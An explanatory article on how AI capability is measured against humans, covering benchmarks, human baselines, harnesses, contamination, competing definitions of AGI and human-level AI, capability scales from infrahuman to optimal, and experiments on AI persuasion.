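# AI capability levels and the differing skill profiles of humans and machines

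## What it takes to compare a machine with people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that would normally require human thought, such as translating, diagnosing illness or writing software. Researchers, companies and governments often describe how good these programs are by comparing them with people. Some use levels, which are named stages that run from below an unskilled adult to beyond any human. Others use a capability profile, which gives a system's score on each skill. Both methods first require a comparison between the machine and some group of people.

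The results can look contradictory. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school students. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car behind. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence", according to an April 2026 article by Cade Metz, reprinted in The Indian Express. Nobody can say whether such systems reason better or worse than people without specifying which kind of reasoning, which people, and how to mark the answers.

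### Tasks, skills, capabilities and benchmarks

A task is one piece of work, such as answering Weeraman's question or reconciling a month's accounts. A skill is an ability that carries across many related tasks, such as arithmetic or planning. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo uses "skill" for things people learn, like programming in Python, and "ability" for the more basic capacities that let them learn, but here "skill" covers both. A machine's success at one task is poor evidence that it will succeed at another. Computers overtook the best human chess players in the late 1990s, but Hernández-Orallo points out that AI needed another 20 years and completely different methods to reach human level at Go.

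A capability is what a system can do when properly prompted and equipped. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are what a system tends to do. The car question shows why the two can differ. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put a car-wash version of it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials in each of six conditions. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Its score rose to only 30% when it was given facts about the car and where it was parked, to 85% when it was given a general instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, and to 100% when it was given everything together.

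So the model had the capability but didn't show it without the right prompt. That prompt can also stop working when other instructions surround it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same reasoning instruction worked 100 times out of 100 by itself, but only 0% to 30% of the time inside a commercial product's long set of standing instructions. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, unless the testers tried hard to bring it out.

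A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking them, used as a proxy for a skill that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that is marked by exact match with the right answer and is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that reasoning includes continuing a number sequence, working through a syllogism and planning a multi-step search, and that a test can easily leave some of these out. He argues that researchers should map how a skill relates to its tasks and to neighbouring skills before writing any test items. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers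 mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

### A list, a baseline and a marking rule

Any comparison needs a list of skills, a human baseline (the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks) and a scoring rule. Changing any of them can change the conclusion.

A comparison between machines and people depends on which tasks it includes. If it includes only competition mathematics, the AI systems of 2025 rank with the strongest teenagers in the world. Driving gives a very different result. In September 2026, three researchers gave leading general-purpose models control of a Toyota Corolla on a short course marked with cones in a car park. Of 11 attempts, eight got no further than 11% of the way round, according to 4troxoi's *Έβαλαν το ChatGPT να οδηγήσει αυτοκίνητο*, a Greek motoring report. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second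 try.

The scoring rule matters just as much. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the car-wash question once, and 11 correctly chose to drive. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, only five were right every time, and one that had passed the single trial failed all ten.

Wunderlich also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Most readers would guess a much higher figure, which is a good reason to measure human baselines instead of assuming them. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and Wunderlich calls it about as reliable as the average human. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the human figure is the share of people who were right when asked once, while the model's figure is how often one model was right when asked ten times. A person who sees the catch would presumably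 see it every time.

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 and found a comparison with people in 32.4%. Where baselines exist, they differ so much that scores from separate tests aren't directly comparable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts several together but cautions readers about this. Its baseline is general physicians without access to search in one row and subject experts in another, while the baseline for household chores is set at 100% on the grounds that people routinely do them. Readers can't tell what "better than humans" refers to without details about the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use.

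### Which people?

Four baselines come up again and again.

The median adult is the one in the middle when adults are ranked by score, so the median depends on which adults are included. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, prefer the whole world's population, because the people who take these tests are often those who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. Since nobody can test the whole world, they have language models estimate its success rate from a smaller sample. They checked this method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The average error was three or four percentage points on a set of verbal and number puzzles, but 12 to 16 points on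 an international school test, where the raw subgroup results tracked the full sample more closely than the models' estimates did. The idea is attractive, but it seems too early to rely on it when a machine's score is close to the human median.

A skilled worker is the natural baseline for questions about jobs or specialist knowledge. Romero and colleagues put the score of experts in the field at about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

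The best individual sets a higher standard, which depends on how many people the testers recruit. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in choosing AI experiments, drew on 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as its baseline. The better of two experts is a demanding standard, but it isn't the best in the world. Adding a third expert could raise the baseline but not lower it.

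An organisation can do things that none of its members can. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which looks beyond human-level systems to artificial superintelligence (ASI), considers the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve. However, nobody has a measured score for such a group.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose a system scores 80 out of 100 on a bookkeeping test.

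| Human baseline | Its score | Where the system's 80 stands |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 50 | 30 points ahead |
| Typical working bookkeeper | 84 | 4 points behind |
| Best individual tested | 98 | 18 points behind |
| Accounting firm whose staff check one another's work | 99 | 19 points behind |

One headline could truthfully announce that AI beats humans at bookkeeping, and another that it can't match a bookkeeper.

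Points alone don't show how unusual a score is. A percentile does: it is the percentage of the reference group that scores lower. The other common measure uses the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of people's scores from their average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). Suppose adults average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. The system's distance from the average is then

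(80 − 50) / 15 = 2 standard deviations.

If adults' scores follow a bell curve, about 98% of adults score below the system's 80, which puts it at the 98th percentile. Working bookkeepers' scores vary less. If they average 84 with a standard deviation of 5, a score of 80 is (80 − 84) / 5 = −0.8 standard deviations from their average, or about the 21st percentile.

Standard deviations show the improvement of strong systems more clearly than percentiles, which barely change near the top. If the system improves from 80 to 95, it gains a full standard deviation against adults, but its percentile rises only from about 98 to 99.9. However, standard deviations depend heavily on how varied the group is. Far from the average, they also rely on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, which is hard to check because few people score there.

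Hernández-Orallo recommends using percentiles instead of treating the human average as the threshold for "human-level" performance. *Quantifying construct validity* describes benchmark results that are likewise called "superhuman" for beating average human accuracy. By that usage, the invented system is superhuman at bookkeeping, although 79% of bookkeepers outscore it.

### The model, the harness and the tools

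It also matters exactly what was tested. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. People mostly use it inside a harness (some papers say "scaffold"), the surrounding software that supplies instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser. The model and harness together are called the system.

The harness can greatly change a model's score. CORE-Bench Hard asks a system to reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In its entry *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists Anthropic's model at 33% with a general-purpose harness and 42% with the benchmark's own. Its entry for *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding harness, lists the same model at 78%. After also correcting some grading errors, the maintainers of *CORE-Bench Hard* declared the benchmark solved. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026)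 reports a smaller gap for Opus 4.5 on a set of programming tasks, 45.9% against 55.4%, and argues that every such score depends on both the model and the harness.

Later, more systematic tests suggest that gaps this size are not typical. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models under three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, while the model explained 2.7% and the harness 0.3%, though the harness could double the cost. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found a 14-point difference for one model, but which harness helped varied from model to model. A harness may therefore matter little on average but still strongly affect a particular system's score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sensibly recommends using several harnesses to evaluate a model, but testing a product in the harness it ships with.

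Safety filters can make a model score below its ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 93% to 56% on GPQA Diamond in tests that ran into its safety filters. The higher score is closer to what the model can do, and the lower one is closer to what the public could get from it.

People have a harness too, in the loose sense that they work with calculators, reference books and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues liken crediting a model with everything its harness adds to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They require, at a minimum, that people in the baseline get the same tools as the machine. Otherwise, the tools account for part of the measured gap. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same computing budget, time and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. It forbade them AI help only with designing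 experiments and interpreting results, which was the part it meant to measure.

Even when people and machines have the same tools, those tools can change what a test measures. A history test that allows web search measures searching more than memory. Hernández-Orallo would still let people use their everyday tools, since hardly anyone now writes without a spell checker, and a test that bans such tools measures an unrealistic situation. The right policy on tools depends on whether the comparison is about unaided skill or about getting work done.

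### Contamination

A comparison can meet all these conditions and still mislead if the test questions were in the system's training data. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are public. Researchers call the presence of test items in this text contamination. When a test is contaminated, a high score may reflect memory of those items and be a poor guide to performance on new ones. People also study past exams, but they read far less text than a language model is trained on.

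Reusing old questions raises the risk of contamination, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed did so. Contamination can also enter through the harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of the official harnesses for τ-bench, a test of customer-service systems, loads worked examples that overlap with the test. The usual defence is to keep the test items private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, or to write new ones. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, which is partly why the 2025 result was impressive.

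The car question has the opposite problem. It spread widely online in early 2026. When Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, later put it to newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly, while GPT-5.5 still said to walk. The correct answer might reflect better reasoning or only the question's fame. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) offers a better check, with 1,145 new questions that hide an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, behind distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model had already got wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

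## Weak, strong, general and human-level AI

People were calling AI systems "weak", "strong" or "general" long before most of these tests existed, and they have never agreed on what the words mean. "Strong AI" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two almost unrelated meanings.

### Having a mind and having many skills

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used "weak" and "strong" AI to name two views about computers and the mind. On the weak view, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists test their hypotheses precisely. On the strong view, a computer running the right program literally understands things, and the program also explains how people understand them. Searle did not object to the weak view, but he thought the strong one was false.

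His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story of the kind it handled, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's program could draw similar conclusions, and believers in strong AI held that the program therefore understood the stories.

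Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, based only on their shapes. Even if he got so good at this that his answers were indistinguishable from a native speaker's, he would still not understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

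One common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. Some defenders would then say that his head contains a second system that does, but Searle thought this assumed what they needed to show. Comparisons of capability don't have to settle the matter, and no test of performance could, because Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

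The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" in the second sense, for machines with broad abilities at or beyond the human level, and "narrow AI" for the opposite. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", an odd word for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He also disliked the clash with Searle's use of the term. The confusion has grown since, and an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, lists AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence among the things "strong AI" can mean.

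A system could be strong in either sense without being strong in the other. If the believers were right about Schank's program, it understood its stories but could do little else, so it was strong in Searle's sense but very narrow. If the man in the room had a far larger rulebook that covered law, medicine and mathematics, the room would have broad ability, but if Searle is right, there would still be no understanding of Chinese anywhere in it.

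### Where "AGI" came from

"Narrow AI", meaning a system with one skill or a few, is a less confusing term than "weak AI". Its usual opposite today is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The phrase's earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. He added that they need not be conscious, so AGI was separate from Searle's question from the start.

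The phrase didn't catch on until others reinvented it. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title was too provocative because, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

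### Rival definitions, tried on four cases

Gubrud's definition depends on whether a machine can take over human work. OpenAI's 2018 charter is stricter, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, also lists purely financial thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. These measure a system's economic effect, and a narrow product could pass the first if it sold well enough.

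Other definitions are based on cognitive ability, regardless of its economic value. METR describes the common version as AI that matches or exceeds humans on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* requires only median human performance on most of them, while a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses a well-educated adult as the standard.

The last kind of definition is about learning. The ARC Prize foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system with every skill built in but no ability to learn new ones might pass a cognitive test without meeting this definition.

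The table applies the definitions to a pocket calculator, AlphaGo (the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and one ordinary adult. It includes the adult, who isn't artificial, because a definition that people don't meet may not mean what it seems to.

| Definition of AGI | Calculator | AlphaGo | GPT-6 Astra | One adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
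| Can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military work (Gubrud) | No | No | Not shown | Partly, after training |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No | No | Not shown | No |
| Reaches the median human on most cognitive tasks (*From AGI to ASI*) | No | No | Depends on the task list | Some adults do |
| Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | No | No | Yes on one test, unproven beyond it | For many skills |

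A calculator and AlphaGo each excel at one task and fail at everything else. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Musser explains this by treating level and generality as separate dimensions. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they could barely write. Unlike the calculator, AlphaGo learned its skill, but it learned only Go and needed far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

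Astra is hard to classify. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that it may mark the arrival of AGI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, in Business Standard, compares the model with OpenAI's own definition of AGI and reports scores of 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. These scores suggest breadth and some autonomy, but the article gives no human score on either test, so they can't show that Astra outperforms people at most work.

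The evidence on learning is better, and it has changed quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. People solved all of the games, while every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026, according to The Decoder. The scoring exaggerated this gap because it squares a player's efficiency relative to people. A system that needs ten times as many moves as the human baseline gets (1/10)², or 1%.

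By September Astra had scored 99.9%, using a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels, it used fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. With the foundation's standard harness, where the model had to rely on notes it chose to keep, the best score was 62.7%.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, since the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules. Another reason for caution is that the test counts the moves a player makes inside a game but not its prior experience, which for a language model includes an enormous amount of text. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people after reading far less than they do. Astra is nowhere near that standard. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes almost the opposite view of what counts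 as AGI, so he and Bach could disagree about the label even if they agreed on every test score. He argues that AGI arrived with the first models to master language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

The adult does surprisingly badly against these definitions. Nobody outperforms other people at most kinds of paid work, so no human meets OpenAI's definition. About half of adults are below the median on any one cognitive task. Few people could learn to play chess like a grandmaster or prove new theorems however long they studied, although those are skills that humans can acquire. Definitions that mention "humans" often describe what people can do collectively, which is a much higher standard than what one person can do.

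### What "human-level" leaves open

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, defines "human-level AI" as AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do. It then shows that this definition leaves much undecided, even though the term sounds more concrete than "AGI".

It is unclear which human baseline an AI must match to be called human-level, and which abilities count. Hardly anyone thinks it must look human. Many people care only about economically valuable skills, and for some purposes skill in a single field, such as AI research, is enough.

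The EA Forum entry distinguishes a system that reaches human level in each capacity from one that does so in aggregate, with strengths making up for weaknesses. The aggregate definition requires deciding how much skill at chess, for example, makes up for a lack of skill at cooking, and nobody has a principled way to do this. Under the stricter definition, a machine must be at least as good as people at every skill, so it will probably be far better at many of them by the time it catches up on the last. AI Impacts therefore warns that the effects people expect from human-level AI may arrive before any system technically qualifies. Gubrud expected much the same in 1997, when he wrote that AI would probably develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

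Cost also matters. A machine might do everything a person can but cost ten billion dollars a year to run, and AI Impacts thinks that whether to call it human-level depends on the purpose of the definition. A machine that matches people at any price is enough to raise the question of whether it might acquire resources illicitly. Effects on jobs and economic growth depend on a machine that is about as cheap as a person.

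The game test gives a rough illustration. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $18,800. That would be about $139 a game if the run had covered all 135 games in the series, but it covered fewer, so the actual cost per game was higher. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra had therefore reached human level on these games, but at a higher cost than the human testers.

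The hardest question is whether a machine must do what people do or only provide something buyers will accept instead. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing all hairdressers while giving haircuts that are slightly worse in some ways but very cheap. Suppose a customer values a human haircut at $50 and it costs $40, while the same customer values a machine haircut at $45 and it costs $5. The customer gains $10 from the hairdresser and $40 from the machine. If most people are like this customer, hairdressers will lose nearly all their trade to a machine that gives worse haircuts.

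If "human-level" requires equal quality, this machine falls short. The same could happen in one occupation after another, so machines could replace everyone without ever being human-level. If the term only requires that buyers prefer the machine, it is far too broad, because companies already pay more for some microscopes than for a worker, and a microscope is not a superhuman intelligence.

AI Impacts doesn't find a clear line between the two, and there may not be one. The sensible choice depends on the purpose. Someone forecasting employment should ask what buyers will accept, while someone asking whether a machine could do original science should look at the quality of the work.

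Survey researchers have tried to avoid the problem with a new term, "high-level machine intelligence", but it now has two meanings. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom use it for AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the 2016 and 2022 expert surveys that AI Impacts describes, it means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except for tasks like jury service where being human is an advantage. The haircutting machine fails the second definition because its haircuts are cheaper but not better. It might meet the first, depending on how its haircuts compare with a typical hairdresser's.

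### Are people general?

All these definitions treat people as the model of general ability. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun, argue that this is a mistake. They argue that evolution shaped people for a limited set of tasks that mattered to survival, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't see our blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but would lose to a program that isn't particularly hard to write. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good at it only by human standards.

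They also hold that a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that each popular definition fails at least one of these criteria. Ability at literally everything isn't feasible, and they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. Definitions based on the human range aren't consistent, because that range isn't truly general. OpenAI's definition isn't measurable, because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks.

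They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to do best, as with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and they doubt that one system will ever be the best at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry.

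Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of argument. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They called the brain extremely general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

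Human abilities do seem to have a limited range, but that isn't much of an objection to defining AGI by that range. *From AGI to ASI* treats universal AI as a theoretical endpoint far beyond AGI, so its definition of AGI doesn't require the ability to solve every possible problem. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence", which is a reason to measure AI against them even if their range has limits. Goertzel conceded years ago that no real system will ever be totally general, but held that some are more general than others. If generality comes in degrees, a person who can cook, drive, read a contract and comfort a child is far more general than AlphaGo.

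The Carlsen example is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. It shows that people play chess poorly compared with what is possible, whereas generality concerns how many things they can do at a useful level. The "no free lunch" theorem covers all possible problems, most of which have no structure that anyone could learn, so it has little bearing on the problems people face. The proposed replacement still depends on the human range, because it requires a system that can learn to beat people at any task *humans can do*. The system must also extend to "useful" tasks outside that range, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't define usefulness.

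The point about aims is still a good one. Researchers who want cures for diseases may do better to build excellent specialist systems than to wait for one system that matches people at everything. The complaint that nobody can measure OpenAI's definition of AGI also seems fair. Neither point makes "AGI" meaningless, as long as whoever uses the term defines it.

### The AI effect

Even a clear definition can shift as machines improve, because people often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a program has it. This is known as the AI effect. After Deep Blue's victory, critics said it had won by brute-force calculation rather than by understanding chess. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI and are now ordinary engineering.

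This can be simply moving the goalposts, but sometimes the original test was a poor one. Chess turned out to be poor evidence of breadth, because Deep Blue beat the world champion without being good at thinking in general. In 1960, though, it was reasonable to suppose that any machine able to beat a chess champion would need that general ability.

One way to tell the difference is to check what people said before the result came in. When ARC Prize published its human data, it took the gap between people and machines on its games as proof that AGI had not arrived. After Astra closed most of that gap, the foundation said the result didn't prove AGI had arrived. The two statements are compatible, though they resemble the AI effect, and the foundation had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. A system that fails a test any AGI should pass is not an AGI, but a system that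 passes could still fail other such tests. However, people could use this reasoning to reject every result indefinitely unless someone also names one that would be enough.

Musser points out that researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep the two distinct, but the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it.

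## Ability in a single skill, from below human to optimal

Terms like "human-level" are easier to define for one skill than for all skills at once, but ability in a single skill still has many levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, describes eight in *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a page on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. Most of the examples come from chess.

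| Level | What it means | Example | What people can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators can't | Chess in 1966, against a master | None of its tactics will surprise them |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but makes some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master | A tactic may surprise them, but the result won't |
| Par-human | Wins some games and loses others | A home chess computer in 1991, against a strong amateur | They can't count on winning |
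| High-human | Matches exceptionally good people | Chess just before 1996 | It will probably find the strategies they would find |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 | They can't foresee everything it will do |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves it | Chess in about 2016 | It won't miss an opportunity that they can see |
| Strongly superhuman | Far better than people, in a skill that leaves a lot of room above them | Go in 2017 | It may win from a much worse position, or faster than they can react |
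| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers in 2007 | No later system will improve on it |

The levels don't always come in this order. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect program is optimal without being superhuman. A program can also be far stronger than any person and still have odd weaknesses that experts notice, which makes it strongly superhuman but not efficient.

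Arbital also mentions Wikipedia's shorter scale, which has five classes: sub-human, par-human, high-human, super-human and optimal. This scale compares a machine with people in general, so "par-human" means about as good as most people and "high-human" means better than most. Yudkowsky instead compares the machine with particular people, often its operators. The home chess computer of 1991 was par-human on his scale because it was an even match for a strong amateur, but high-human on the shorter scale because most people can't play chess nearly that well. The shorter scale is easier to apply, but it has no class for "efficient", which is the most original part of Yudkowsky's version.

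### Efficient and optimal

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a system as efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. The idea comes from financial markets. Share prices are sometimes badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which large companies' shares will move by 10% over the next month. Someone who claims to know is probably mistaken. Similarly, if you think you have found a better move than an efficient chess program, you have probably overlooked something.

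An efficient system can therefore make many mistakes, as long as people can't tell beforehand what they will be, while an optimal system makes none. Efficiency depends on what people know about the system, so it can be lost if they learn something new about the system's weaknesses, whereas optimality depends only on the task.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares two generations of chess programs. Someone playing a 1985 program might notice that it moved its queen too often. An ordinary player would find no such habit in a 2015 program, and could explain its moves only by saying that they made winning more likely.

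It is less clear whether chess programs are efficient relative to grandmasters. The scale puts them at that level by about 2016, when teams of people and computers were starting to lose to computers alone, but the evidence is thin, according to a note. Arbital's page on efficiency says that an apparent mistake by a chess program may still be a real one. According to a reader's comment on Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the best programs still misjudged some "fortresses", endgames in which the stronger side can't break through, although people could solve them. If so, those programs weren't quite efficient relative to experts, even if human help rarely changed a result.

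A system can be better than people at a skill without being efficient. Large companies do things that no individual could, but Arbital points out that their share prices often jump when they fire their chief executives. Investors had seen the mistake for years but couldn't correct it.

One commenter on that page doubted that the threshold matters much, because a machine can become valuable or dangerous once it is better than people in some ways, long before it reaches the point where they can't improve on anything it does. That seems right, and it makes efficiency a poor warning threshold. Defenders of the concept use it more narrowly, to answer people who predict that a very capable system will choose a plan when they can already see a better one.

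Showing that a system is optimal requires a proof, and few interesting games have one. Researchers "weakly solved" checkers in 2007, meaning they found a strategy that guarantees at least a draw from the opening position. AI Impacts notes that this strategy doesn't give the best move in every position that could follow a mistake. A program that plays this way could still get better at beating weak players, so even in checkers "optimal" depends on the goal.

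In Go, proofs of perfect play exist only for tiny boards. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved boards of up to 30 points, whereas a standard board has 361. Their program proved that Black wins by 12 points on a four-by-seven board if both sides play perfectly, by showing that Black still wins if White starts with 11.5 extra points but that White wins with 12.5. Under a simpler rule about repeated positions, Black wins the same board by 28, so perfect play under one set of rules can be a mistake under another. Nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play on the full board.

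### When one score settles the matter

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is rated *d* points higher, that player's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902. The human record at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851. A 51-point lead gives an expected score of only 57%, so Rybka was better than every person but would not have won every game, which Yudkowsky's definition of superhuman requires. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558 and had an expected score of about 98% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882, the highest rating any human had reached by then.

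The ratings for people and programs come from different lists, so these percentages are approximate. But the gap is now so large that no reasonable adjustment would change the conclusion. Deep Blue's match against Kasparov in 1997 was weaker evidence, because the weaker player can win a short match.

### Persuasion

Persuasion has no agreed rating, and results depend on the audience and what they are asked to do. The best evidence comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

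The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

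The AI systems' apparently superhuman performance seems to come from writing more, not from making better use of the same number of words. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Speed helps a campaign that works by text message, but it would count for less in a spoken debate.

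The lead also depends on the audience. It was 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with fairly high agreement, perhaps because their agreement had less room to rise. Everyone in the experiments had volunteered and was talking to a stranger. A friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive than any of the persuaders tested.

The stakes were also low. In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21p. This is a large relative difference, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is not much like changing one's vote or signing up to a monthly donation. The effects on opinion also faded. When the researchers contacted people from those experiments again, typically ten months later, the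 AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

Participants in these experiments weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but telling them might not have mattered. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a chatbot labeled as AI with an unlabeled one. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, although nearly everyone shown the label remembered it. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people did reduce its effect. People usually know what a charity fundraiser wants, so a fair comparison of human and machine persuaders would disclose the aims of both.

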